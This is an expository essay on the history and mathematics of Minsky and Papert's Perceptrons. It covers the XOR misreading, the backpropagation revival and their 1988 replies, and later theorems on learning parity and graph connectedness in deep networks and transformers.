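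This account describes well how people used the theorems, and it applies to Rosenblatt's early promises as much as to his critics. But it understates Papert and Minsky's own responsibility. They had set out to dispel a misconception about intelligence as well as to sort tasks, and they had dismissed most of the writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value". Papert also admits there was "some hostility" behind the research. Olazaran points out that neural networks were respectable again by 1988, so Papert had a reason to say that others had appropriated his work.

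Berkeley (1997), in *A Revisionist History of Connectionism*, doubts that there were two hostile camps. Minsky had built a neural network machine before he took up symbolic programs, and he told Berkeley that he changed direction around 1955, largely at the suggestion of his friend Ray Solomonoff. Berkeley also cites Minsky's proof that a neural network can simulate any finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states. Berkeley dates the proof to 1972, after *Perceptrons*, but it had already appeared in Minsky's 1967 textbook. John von Neumann, usually associated with the serial computer, showed that a network of unreliable units could work reliably if several units did the same job.

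Berkeley dates most of the hostility to the 1980s, when new converts to neural networks exaggerated the differences and defenders of symbolic AI responded the same way. He is right that people moved between the approaches. But he relies heavily on what Minsky told him in 1994, and Rosen and Yovits remembered plenty of hostility from the 1960s. Berkeley acknowledges in his notes that Papert had confirmed some of it.

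*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes *Perceptrons* as an "excommunication" by which the symbolic school took control of what counted as an intelligent machine. The paper also compares the influence of the two approaches, using about 106,000 publications on neural networks and 66,000 on symbolic AI. For each period, it counts the works from that period that each group of publications cites. By this measure, symbolic AI gained on neural networks from the early 1960s and led from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s.

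Their figures fit the history of the three American groups better than they fit the idea that neural networks were expelled from the field in 1969, because the lead began several years before the book. But the method shows which works later authors chose to cite, which may not match how many people were working on each approach at the time. It would also miss some of the influence of Widrow's work if engineers cited it in papers on adaptive filters that never mention neural networks.

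### How the book shrank to exclusive-or

In the same passage, Cardon and colleagues write that Minsky and Papert demonstrated that neural networks could not compute exclusive-or (XOR). Teachers and popular writers often sum up the book this way. The summary is wrong about neural networks in general and even about the perceptrons in the book, which can compute XOR with a single feature that depends on both inputs.

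The mistake grew out of a true result about parity. By the parity theorem, a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its features depends on all the points. Parity for two points is XOR, so computing XOR requires a feature that depends on both. Berkeley's outline of the standard history moves from the perceptron's inability to calculate parity to its inability to learn XOR without mentioning this condition on the features.

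Some earlier accounts kept more of the mathematics. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leaders of the revival in the 1980s, who wrote that perceptrons cannot compute parity or connectedness without "absurdly large numbers of predicates", meaning features. This statement includes a condition, but the main theorems are about how many points a feature must depend on, not how many features there are. Papert himself left out any condition in 1988, when he described XOR as one of the things "a one-layer net cannot do", which is true only if the inputs connect directly to the output.

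Later writers often left out parity and connectedness or gave them less weight than XOR. Lehigh University's exhibition page *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry* presents XOR as one of the main flaws that Minsky and Papert found in Rosenblatt's design. Yet XOR was no obstacle to the Mark I. Triple Ampersand's essay criticises the official history and discusses connectedness, but still describes XOR as the most influential objection in AI.

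Teachers like XOR because it needs only a four-row table and a drawing of a square, whereas the parity theorem needs an argument about rearrangements and polynomials. It also leads straight into the next lesson, since one hidden unit solves it. But XOR has only two input points, so it can't show how a perceptron's requirements grow with the size of the picture, which is what Minsky and Papert were measuring. And because the remedy is so simple, students may wonder why anyone gave up over it.

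Minsky and Papert's theorems did not condemn networks with more layers, as Strick van Linschoten (2021) rightly says in *Held back by misunderstanding*. In his account, the book shows that a one-layer network cannot learn XOR and later that more layers solve the problem completely, but "for some reason" people ignore the fix. However, the researchers who mattered most, Rosenblatt, Widrow and Nilsson, all knew that more layers would help and had looked for a way to train them.

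A teacher can avoid this mistake in a few words. On a University of Washington course slide about the history of neural networks, the entry for 1969 states that Minsky and Papert proved "limitations of single-layer perceptron networks". The entry for 1986 describes backpropagation as a "method for training multilayer networks".

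## What did the revival of the 1980s refute, and how did the authors answer?

Backpropagation solved the problem that Widrow, Rosenblatt and Nilsson had failed to solve in the 1960s. It computes how each weight in a multilayer network should change to reduce the output error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described it in a technical report, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), which became a chapter of the same name in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the best-known book of the connectionist revival. They also published a short account in *Nature*, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986).

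Rumelhart and colleagues tried their method on problems from *Perceptrons* and wrote that Minsky and Papert had been too pessimistic. Rumelhart's group was not the first to train several layers, and David Parker and Yann LeCun independently arrived at similar methods at about the same time.

### How an error reaches a hidden unit

A hard threshold gives a trainer almost no information about how to adjust the weights of a hidden unit. Suppose the unit has a threshold of 0 and its weighted sum is −0.3. Raising one of its weights by 0.01 leaves the unit off and the network's answer unchanged, so the trainer can't tell whether the change was in the right direction. The slope of the unit's output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite.

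Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, the logistic function. If *s* is a unit's weighted sum, its output is *o* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). The output is 0.5 when *s* is 0, and it approaches 1 when *s* is large and 0 when *s* is very negative. A constant added to the sum, called the bias, serves as the threshold. The slope of the curve is *o*(1 − *o*), which is never zero, so even a small change in the sum changes the output a little. The function also has to be nonlinear. If it were a straight line, the hidden units would be useless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum of the inputs.

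In a network with one hidden layer and one output unit, training starts with a forward pass, which computes the outputs of the hidden units and then the network's answer, *o*. If the right answer is *t*, the output unit's error signal is δ = (*t* − *o*)*o*(1 − *o*), its error multiplied by the slope of its curve. A hidden unit affects the error only through the output unit, so its error signal is δ*vh*(1 − *h*), where *h* is its output and *v* is the weight of its connection to the output unit. Each weight then changes by the product of the step size, the input carried by its connection, and the error signal of the unit that receives that input.

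For example, suppose a hidden unit's output is 0.5, its weight *v* is 4, and the output unit has a bias of −2. The output unit's sum is 0, so the answer is 0.5. If the right answer is 1, the output unit's error signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the hidden unit's is 0.125 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. With a step size of 1, *v* rises by 0.0625, and the weight from an active input to the hidden unit rises by 0.125. If *v* had been −4 and the bias 2, the hidden unit's error signal would have been −0.125 and that input weight would have fallen, because the hidden unit's output would have been lowering the answer.

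So the trainer no longer has to know the right answer for a hidden unit. In deeper networks, the calculation moves back one layer at a time, and a unit that feeds several others sums the contributions from all of them. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, whereas testing every weight separately would take one forward pass per weight. With no hidden units and a linear output, the procedure is Widrow and Hoff's LMS rule.

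Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, backpropagation has no guarantee of success. It always moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error although better weights exist elsewhere. The weights also have to start at small random values, because hidden units that start out identical receive identical corrections and stay identical. Only experiments could show how much these problems mattered.

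### What the networks learned

The networks were tiny, and most of them needed thousands of passes through the training patterns.

| Task | Hidden units | Patterns | Passes | Total presentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 4 | 558 | 2,232 |
| Parity of four points | 4 | 16 | 2,825 | 45,200 |
| Symmetry of six points | 2 | 64 | 1,208 | 77,312 |
| Symmetry of six points (*Nature*) | 2 | 64 | 1,425 | 91,200 |
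| Adding two two-bit numbers | 3 | 16 | 3,020 | 48,320 |

The step size was 0.5 for XOR, parity and addition but 0.1 for symmetry, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

In the XOR network, the inputs connected to the output unit both directly and through one hidden unit. The hidden unit learned to switch on when both inputs were off, and to turn the output unit off. In the usual hand-built solution, the hidden unit switches on when both inputs are on. Rumelhart and colleagues trained XOR networks hundreds of times, and training got stuck in a local minimum only twice. Both failures were in a version with two hidden units and no direct connections, and a larger step size let the network escape.

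The parity network learned to count inactive points by switching on as many hidden units as there were inactive points. These units' connections to the output unit had alternating positive and negative weights. The same design, but counting active points, disproves Minsky and Papert's 1971 remark about Gamba perceptrons. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of the network's solution until their program found it.

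In the symmetry task, the network had to detect whether the second half of a row of six points mirrored the first. In each hidden unit, the weights from two mirrored points were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetric pattern gave a sum of zero. The three sizes were in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible patterns on one side gave a different total, which only its mirror image on the other side could cancel. The two hidden units had opposite weights, so any asymmetric pattern switched on one of them, which turned the output unit off.

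Symmetry about a fixed centre has order 2, so it is not a hard property in Minsky and Papert's sense. For each mirrored pair of points, a perceptron needs only one feature, which is on when the two points differ. A person would have had to supply those features, whereas the multilayer network learned features of its own, which was the real advance over Rosenblatt's machines.

Learning addition was less reliable. With the minimum of two hidden units, about half the runs failed because the network used the wrong hidden unit for the first digit and could not carry into the next. In those runs it got every sum right except 3 + 3, for which it answered 4. With one extra hidden unit, it always succeeded.

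### Was the pessimism misplaced?

Minsky and Papert had called the extension to multilayer networks sterile and asked others to test that judgment. Rumelhart and colleagues quoted the passage and replied that "their pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was misplaced". They had no guarantee that their method would solve every solvable problem, but they wrote that in practice it found a solution "in virtually every case".

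Backpropagation's few working examples were enough to refute the idea that hidden units could not be made to learn, though they were neither the powerful convergence theorem nor the profound reason for failure that Minsky and Papert had imagined. Backpropagation also did well by a standard from the 1969 book, in which Minsky and Papert wrote that the important question was how a machine's learning time compared with trying settings at random or one after another. The symmetry network has 17 weights and biases. If each could take just ten values, there would be 10¹⁷ settings to try, but backpropagation found a good one in fewer than 100,000 presentations.

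The experiments provide much less evidence about performance on new examples. For XOR, parity, symmetry and addition, training covered every possible pattern, so there were no new ones to test. Rumelhart and colleagues admitted that on small problems the method sometimes found solutions that did not generalise.

The *Nature* paper includes a better test, which uses two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. The network learned 100 of the 104 facts of the form "Colin has an aunt, Jennifer" and then completed the other four correctly. Its hidden units came to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family, none of which was explicit in the input. This was good evidence that a network could discover useful features, although four facts are a very small test set.

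Another experiment used a problem from *Perceptrons*, telling a T from a C in any position and in four orientations. Each letter consists of five squares, and the distances between pairs of squares are the same for both, so a perceptron needs features that depend on at least three squares. Rumelhart and colleagues gave each hidden unit a patch of three by three squares and made all the hidden units share the same weights, so whatever the network learned in one place applied everywhere. It learned the task in 5,000 to 10,000 presentations of the eight patterns.

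Both sides could find support in this result. The network learned the feature through training, but people had chosen the patches and the shared weights, the kind of prior structure Minsky and Papert had called for in 1969.

### Keeping one layer and dropping the limit on order

Backpropagation avoided the limits described in the book by learning the features. Kernel methods used a single layer of learned weights and avoided the limits by allowing features that depend on the whole picture. The difficulty had always been the number of such features. A mask, for example, is a feature that is on when every point in a chosen set is active, and a retina of 400 points has 2⁴⁰⁰ masks.

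A computer can use all these masks without listing them. Each correction under Rosenblatt's rule adds or subtracts the current picture's active features from the weights, so the final weights combine the features of the pictures that the machine misclassified. To classify a new picture, the computer only has to compute how many active features that picture shares with each of the misclassified ones. If two pictures have *c* active points in common, they share 2ᶜ active masks, counting one that is always on. A formula that gives the overlap between two pictures' features directly is called a kernel.

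For XOR, the computer can store the four pictures with weights of −4 for the blank picture, 3 for each picture with a single active point, and −2 for the full picture, which has both points active. A picture with only the first point active shares one mask with the blank picture, two with itself, one with the other single-point picture and two with the full picture. Multiplying these counts by the weights and adding gives −4 + 6 + 3 − 4 = 1. The sum is 0 for the blank and full pictures, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answers.

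Mark Aizerman, Emmanuel Braverman and Lev Rozonoer published this idea in Moscow in 1964, five years before *Perceptrons*. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik combined it with a training method that makes the margin between the yes and no pictures as wide as possible. This produced the support vector machine, which was one of the most successful methods in machine learning until neural networks overtook it in the 2010s.

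Kernel methods are consistent with the parity theorem because some of their features cover every point. The kernel above lets a machine represent parity without storing the masks, but learning parity with Rosenblatt's rule still takes at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ corrections, just as it does when a machine stores every mask.

### The theorems in the 1988 edition

Minsky and Papert reissued the book in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue. They kept the old text because they thought little of significance had changed since 1969. They also denied that the book had caused perceptron research to decline in the 1970s. They said it declined because researchers had no better way than Rosenblatt's rule to work out which parts of a machine were responsible for its successes and failures, and because perceptrons could not represent the knowledge that hard problems required.

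Minsky and Papert were right that the revival had not refuted their theorems. Networks trained by backpropagation can exceed the limits the theorems set only because the theorems are about a different kind of network. Rumelhart and colleagues did not dispute this, and praised the book's "very careful analysis".

The neural network researcher Jordan Pollack reviewed the new edition in 1989 in a piece titled "No Harm Intended". He criticized how people had interpreted the theorem rather than the theorem itself. He complained that the field had treated a small proof, that local detectors cannot detect a global property such as parity, as a fairly successful attempt to bury the whole idea of neural networks.

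But Minsky and Papert also argued that the new networks would run into trouble as problems grew. In 1969 they had objected to experiments that ignored difficulties which would appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up". In 1988 they applied the same objection to backpropagation.

### Papert and the 2,232 repetitions

Papert made the case to a wider audience in his essay of the same year, using the XOR network, which he called Exor, as his example. It had taken 2,232 repetitions to learn four answers. "Smart or stupid?" he asked. Believers could be impressed that it learned at all, and sceptics could point out how slowly it learned. He thought it more useful to ask which tasks such a machine would learn faster or more slowly, and why.

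That was a good question, but Papert's figure was a poor guide to how many presentations the method needs. Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, found that XOR networks with eight hidden units needed an average of about 450 presentations with a step size of 0.1, but only about 68 with a step size of 0.75. Even if each of the four patterns was presented 68 times, the total is 272, about an eighth of Papert's figure.

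Papert also used Exor to illustrate what he called the cost of holism. The network had to learn to output yes for both one-zero and zero-one with the same weights, though each task is much easier alone. He cited the And/Or theorem as proof that this cost can be arbitrarily large. But the theorem does not cover networks with hidden units, which can use different units for the two tasks.

Papert answered that connectionists had the burden of proof. He said they treated each new kind of network as "innocent until proven guilty" of the perceptron's faults, when they should have suspected it until they could show it didn't have them. That rule is sensible for anyone claiming that a network will work at full size, but it doesn't justify claiming that the network will fail, as Papert did when he wrote that networks "scale very badly".

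He also denied that more powerful computers explained the revival of neural networks. The famous demonstrations ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease", so he attributed the revival to cultural trends, such as excitement about biology and a renewed taste for holistic thinking. But if the experiments were so easy to run in 1970, the failures of the 1960s were a weak reason to expect multilayer networks to keep failing. The field had lacked a known method that worked, or enough people looking for one.

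### Three reasons to expect trouble

One objection in the 1988 epilogue concerned the symmetry network. Its weights double from one mirrored pair to the next, so for a row of 40 points the largest would be 2¹⁹, or 524,288, times the smallest. The weights for parity grow similarly in the original book.

The calculation is correct for a network with two hidden units that works this way, but a network with more hidden units can detect the property without enormous weights. If each mirrored pair has two hidden units, one for each way the two points can differ, all the weights into the hidden units can be 1 or −1. A row of 40 points then needs 40 hidden units.

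Minsky and Papert also expected training to stall, since backpropagation is a form of hill-climbing. Training could get stuck in a local minimum of the error, or the error signal could become very weak. The slope of the logistic curve is at most 0.25, so after ten layers the slopes alone can reduce a signal to less than a millionth of its size. Large weights can partly compensate, but networks with many such layers did prove hard to train. Researchers later made training easier by changing the design, for instance by using units that have a slope of 1 whenever they are active.

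Local minima turned out to be less serious than Minsky and Papert feared. The *Nature* paper reports that bad ones appeared only in networks with barely enough connections for their task. Adding a few connections gave the weights more directions in which to change, which provided ways around the bad minima. Chauvin found that a network learned XOR in about 245 presentations on average with two hidden units and about 120 with 32. These results suggested that making a network larger than necessary could help, but they came from toy problems, so they did not settle Minsky and Papert's worry about what would happen as tasks grew.

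Their third objection was about sampling noise. With six points, a trainer can show the network every pattern before changing the weights. A realistic picture has too many possible patterns for this, so the trainer has to estimate the best change from a sample, and chance differences between samples may hide a weak signal. If a feature agrees with the right answer 50.05% of the time, it takes several million examples to reliably tell it from a coin toss.

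This is a real drawback, because a signal half as strong requires four times as much data. Some tasks may require too much data to be practical. Parity is an extreme case because a feature that leaves out even one point gives no information about the answer. But whether the signals in photographs, speech or text are that weak depends on the data itself, so Minsky and Papert could not have settled the question by studying networks alone.

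### The second generalisation

Minsky and Papert concluded from such arguments that no single uniform network would scale up to realistic problems. They expected intelligence to require many small mechanisms, each suited to a different kind of task. Minsky called this arrangement a society of mind. A perceptron might handle one task and a symbolic program another.

A moderately sized network soon provided a counterexample to the forecast. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train a network with nearly 10,000 adjustable weights to read handwritten digits from American mail. Its early layers applied the same weights to small patches across the image, as in the T and C experiment. It misread about 5% of the digits that were not in its training data.

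Even so, interest in neural networks faded again during the 1990s, and for years the general forecast that they would fail at scale could still seem right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million photographs, also by backpropagation. It easily beat the other entries in a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Far larger networks trained in much the same way now answer questions and write programs, so the forecast was wrong.

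In 1969 Minsky and Papert had moved from theorems about single-layer perceptrons to a judgment about multilayer networks. In 1988 they generalised again, from the difficulties of networks with a handful of hidden units to networks of any size. They were right that success on toy problems need not carry over to large ones, but the same is true of difficulty. The doubling weights in the two-unit symmetry network are little evidence of how a network with more hidden units than it needs would behave.

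Rumelhart and colleagues were extrapolating from the same small experiments, and in 1986 their optimism also went beyond their evidence. But they were more careful, acknowledging that they had not yet tried the method on many very complex problems and reporting the runs that failed.

### What is still in dispute

Minsky never accepted that the revival had answered him. In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in 2011, he gave the example of counting the objects in a picture. He said a network cannot do this by passing signals from layer to layer and needs internal loops.

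This claim is wrong about what is possible. Any network with loops that runs for a limited time has a loop-free equivalent, which uses a separate copy of the network for each step, a point that Rumelhart and colleagues credit to Minsky and Papert themselves. A loop-free network with enough layers can therefore count the objects in a picture of any given size. The remaining questions are how many layers and units it needs as the picture grows, and whether training can find the weights. Minsky was right that a network's success at other tasks doesn't answer them.

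Minsky (2011) made a stronger point about evidence in *Why we should publish failures in AI research*. He complained that researchers almost never report failures, such as showing a machine 4,000 pictures of cats and dogs and finding that it did little better than chance. He said a physicist can win a Nobel Prize for showing that an old theory is not quite right, but an AI researcher who publishes a failure might lose their corporate sponsor. He wanted more institutions that did not depend on quick payoffs.

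When failures go unpublished, a method looks better than it is, and readers can't see which kinds of task it is unsuitable for. But *Perceptrons* gave no figures for the failed experiments it cited. Failures also go out of date, and within a few years of the interview, networks could tell cats from dogs with very few mistakes.

The machine learning researcher Léon Bottou first read *Perceptrons* in the late 1980s and returned to it after neural networks had fallen out of favour and recovered again. In his talk *Perceptrons Revisited* (2015), he asked what the book's view of earlier collapses meant for the new wave of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. After Minsky's death in 2016, MIT Press asked him for a foreword to a new printing. Introducing his *Foreword*, Bottou (2017) wrote that he made progress only after realising that whether the book killed perceptron research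 was "the wrong question". He was more interested in what Minsky and Papert had understood that other researchers had missed in the 1960s and 1980s, and probably still missed.

One good candidate is Minsky and Papert's insistence on finding out how the resources a task requires grow with its size. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on the parity of two to eight points, but their chapter gives training counts only for XOR and for one network with four points. Those two networks had different designs, so we can't tell from the counts how quickly the training required grew with the number of points.

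## Do the proved limits hold for today's networks?

Today's networks can represent parity with few units, so the remaining limit is mainly in training. Researchers have since worked out how the amount of training needed for parity grows with the number of points. How severe this limit is depends on what the network has to learn. For connectedness, the obstacle is the number of layers, and the argument that a fixed number is too few rests on an unproved conjecture.

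The 1969 theorems still hold for perceptrons of limited order, and the one about parity now has a stronger form. The original shows only that such a perceptron misclassifies at least one picture. A lemma in *Separations with Immunity Relative to a Random Oracle in Computational Complexity* (2026), adapted from an older result, gives a lower bound on the number of errors. On a retina of 400 points, a perceptron of order 1 misclassifies at least 48% of pictures and one of order 10 at least 29%, while guessing would misclassify about 50%.

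### Looking for a secret subset

A network with one hidden unit per point can compute parity, so any failure to learn it must have another cause. Most researchers now study a harder task than the one in *Perceptrons*. The right answer is the parity of a secret subset of the points, and the network has to work out from examples which points are in the subset.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network on this task with one hidden layer and ten hidden units per point, more than enough to represent the parity of any subset. The network did worse as the number of points grew, and at about 30 points it was still no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

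The reason is that knowing only part of the subset does not improve accuracy. Suppose the secret points are the first three. A hidden unit that computes the parity of the first two agrees with the right answer whenever the third point is off and disagrees whenever it is on, so on random pictures it is right half the time. The same is true of every wrong subset, however close to the right one, so the trainer cannot find the points one at a time.

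Backpropagation relies on the gradient, which lists how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. With *d* points there are 2ᵈ subsets, and their parities are all uncorrelated. No network can correlate noticeably with more than a few of them, so the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the secret one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that its variance across subsets is at most *G*²/2ᵈ, where *G* measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For 30 points, that limit is about *G*² divided by a billion.

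This bound holds unconditionally for every architecture, so extra layers would not help. The further conclusion that training must fail assumes a tiny error in each gradient. Kim and Suzuki (2024) note in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that the proof works only if an adversary picks the errors to hide the signal. Ordinary rounding errors are not picked this way, but in practice they seem to be enough to make training fail.

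The examples contain enough information to identify the subset. Each one is an equation in even-and-odd arithmetic, and a computer can solve for the subset by ordinary elimination, using a number of examples roughly proportional to *d*. Gradient training loses this information by averaging over many examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that training on very small batches, from specially constructed starting weights, can learn parities in a reasonable time. But such a network in effect emulates a different learning algorithm, so we can infer little from this result about ordinary training.

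Ordinary training does work when only a few points count. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) hid two, three or four points among 10, 20 or 30. For every kind of network they tried, some step size led to success within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*, where *n* is the number of points and *k* the number of secret ones, so training is feasible with three secret points but not with thirty.

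These networks typically stayed at chance for a long time and then improved suddenly. In a million runs, none succeeded very early, as some would have if the networks had been guessing at random. Barak and colleagues found that a hidden unit connected to all the points is very slightly correlated with the secret parity from the start. This makes the gradient slightly different for the weights from the secret points, and repeated steps amplify the difference long before the error falls. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) still builds on this explanation.

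*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) comes close to supplying the profound reason for failure that Minsky and Papert thought someone might find. It proves that a network with a moderately wide hidden layer can represent functions, including some parities, that gradient descent cannot learn in a polynomial number of steps. The result covers training that uses all the data at every step, not the random batches that most people use. It also concerns the worst case, so most of the functions anyone cares about may still be easy to learn.

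### The parity of 1969

When parity depends on every point, as in *Perceptrons*, the network has no subset to find. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) that in this case learning depends on the starting weights. If every weight into the hidden layer starts at 1 or −1, chosen at random, the network learns parity quickly. If the weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, as is much more common, training with slightly noisy gradients does no better than chance in any polynomial number of steps.

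To see why, let an active point count as 1 and an inactive one as −1. A hidden unit with weights of 1 and −1 then has the sum *d* − 2*m*, where *d* is the number of points and *m* is the number at which the picture and the weights disagree. Switching any point changes *m* by one, so the output unit can get the answer from whether *m* is odd or even, although for some hidden units odd and even are always swapped. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve, each point contributes a different amount, and *m* can no longer be read from the sum.

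In one version of the proof, training changes only the output weights. The network is then a single-layer perceptron with random features, much like Rosenblatt's, except that its features give graded outputs. For parity, a number of random features proportional to *d*² is enough if each feature is connected to every point with a weight of 1 or −1. Minsky and Papert's low opinion of random features was therefore too pessimistic in this case, though it was sound for the Mark I, whose units were each connected to only a small part of the picture.

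### Transformers

Current language models are transformers, which process a sequence of symbols using self-attention. Each position assigns weights to the positions available to it and takes a weighted average of their contents. A small feedforward network then processes the result at each position, and further layers repeat both steps.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers with "hard attention", an idealised version in which each attention unit takes information only from the position with the highest weight, cannot compute parity for inputs of every length. Hahn showed that fixing a small share of the symbols, say a tenth, can make every unit give its highest weight to those fixed symbols. The output then depends on a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the input is. Flipping any of the other unfixed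 symbols changes the parity but not the output. The proof doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture, but real transformers use soft attention, which spreads the weight over many positions.

With soft attention, each symbol has some influence, but under Hahn's assumptions that influence shrinks in proportion as the input gets longer. A transformer might therefore still get parity right, but by a smaller margin on longer inputs. Chiang and Cholak (2022) built such a transformer by hand in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*. Its first layer averages the symbols to count the 1s and marks the position with that number. The second layer checks whether the marked position is odd or even. The string 10110 has three 1s, so the first layer marks position 3 and the answer is odd.

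This two-layer network gave the correct answer for strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Chiang and Cholak also showed that layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the values inside a transformer, can make the margin as large as desired. But the transformers they trained on parity in the usual way did not learn it.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proved that no one-layer transformer of fixed width computes parity for all lengths, so two layers are the minimum. This result too is unconditional, and its proof uses something very close to Minsky and Papert's notion of order. In a single layer, the attention average is one weighted sum of the input points divided by another. The layer does only a fixed amount of further work, so its answer depends on a fixed number of perceptrons of bounded order. On an average input of length *n*, such a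 perceptron's answer changes for only about √*n* of the *n* possible single flips, up to a logarithmic factor, while parity changes for all of them.

Their proof of what two layers can do relies on earlier constructions with unrealistic features, such as information about each position that depends on the input's total length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues remove these features with a four-layer design. Language models have dozens of layers, so the theorem about one layer does not restrict them.

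Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer an explanation for why training so rarely finds these solutions. A function's sensitivity is the number of single-symbol changes that alter its answer, averaged over all inputs. They prove that when a transformer computes a function as sensitive as parity, a tiny random change to its weights ruins its answers on long enough inputs. Weights that compute such functions exist, but they are so isolated that gradient training is unlikely to find them.

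Their experiments fit this account. On inputs of 4 to 30 symbols, some transformers learned parity, but their solutions became more fragile as the inputs got longer. For majority, which asks whether more than half the symbols are 1, fragility hardly grew. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the idea to other functions that need high-degree polynomials, linking them to larger weights and sharper error curves. Hahn and Rofin caution that their theorem concerns very long inputs and describes where the solutions lie, not the path of training.

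### Writing down the steps

Both difficulties shrink if the network can write down intermediate results and read them back, which researchers call a scratchpad or chain of thought. For parity, it can go through the symbols and record after each one whether the count so far is odd or even. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next symbol. Hahn and Rofin found that such solutions stayed robust even for inputs of about 300 symbols. This procedure is also the short serial program that Minsky and Papert had compared with the perceptron.

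Kim and Suzuki proved that such steps can make even the parity of a secret subset easy to learn. Their one-layer transformer computes the parity of each pair of secret points, then combines the results in pairs until one is left. If it receives the right answer to every intermediate step during training, it can learn the parity of any subset from a single update of its weights, given enough examples.

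The steps help because they restore the missing correlation. The right pair of points always gives the right intermediate answer, while any other pair is right only half the time. With 64 points, there are 2,016 possible pairs at first, compared with about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets of 32 points. In experiments of this size, a network trained only on the final answers learned nothing, while one given the right intermediate results solved the task. A third network, which had to build on its own intermediate results, made fewer errors on the early steps but never got the final answer right until Kim and Suzuki added a filter to stop bad results from spreading.

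However, whoever prepares the training data must already know the secret subset to supply the intermediate answers. Kim and Suzuki also built XOR into the feedforward part of the network, so training only had to find which results to combine. This is a good example of the "prior structure" that Minsky and Papert thought significant learning required.

### Connectedness and the number of layers

Complexity theorists usually study connectedness in graphs, which consist of vertices with edges between some of them. They ask whether a path leads from one given vertex to another. A picture can be turned into a graph by making each active square a vertex and adding an edge between every two adjacent active squares.

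The main limit on transformers is that one with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that networks of threshold units can solve with a fixed number of layers, if the number of units grows no faster than some power of the input size. Minsky and Papert left almost exactly these networks unexplored.

Connectedness belongs to L, the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input size. As *Lost in Tokenization* (2026) explains, it is among the hardest problems in L, so if a fixed-depth transformer could solve it for graphs of every size, TC⁰ would contain all of L. Most theorists doubt that it does, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), nobody has strong lower bounds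 even for threshold networks with three layers.

Writers sometimes leave the condition out. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) describes transformers' membership in TC⁰ as "implying that they cannot solve problems like graph connectivity". *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) is more careful and bases the limit on an "unproven conjecture" about a class related to L. People made a similar omission when they reduced the parity theorem to a claim about XOR and dropped its restriction on features.

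The AI proofs of October 2026 changed a good deal in this field, but those about these classes did not change the limit. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, lists a proof that random choices give no extra power to programs with logarithmic memory. That proof does not show that TC⁰ is smaller than L. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the same month that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, but the argument about connectedness never relied on that conjecture.

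Some narrower limits are unconditional. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) considers a search that follows one path until it reaches a dead end and then backs up. For dense graphs with *N* vertices, a one-layer transformer that chooses the next vertex correctly needs a size at least proportional to *N*², counting its attention units, their width and their precision. With two layers, a size nearly proportional to *N* is enough. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer with *L* layers must fail on some paths longer than 3ᴸ steps (27 steps for three layers).

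### Is connectedness serial?

Adding layers removes the limit quickly. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, designed a transformer that first records which vertices have an edge between them. In each round it checks, for every two vertices, whether it has already found paths from both to some third vertex, and if so it joins those paths. The longest path it can detect doubles each round, from one step to two, four and eight, so a graph with *n* vertices needs about log₂ *n* rounds.

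The design uses 18 layers plus two for each round, so it can handle 128 vertices with 32 layers and about two billion with 80. It also needs *n*³ blank positions to work in, about two million for 128 vertices and about 10²⁸ for two billion. Merrill and Sabharwal call the two-billion limit "practically unbounded". The number of layers does allow graphs that large, but current hardware cannot process 10²⁸ positions.

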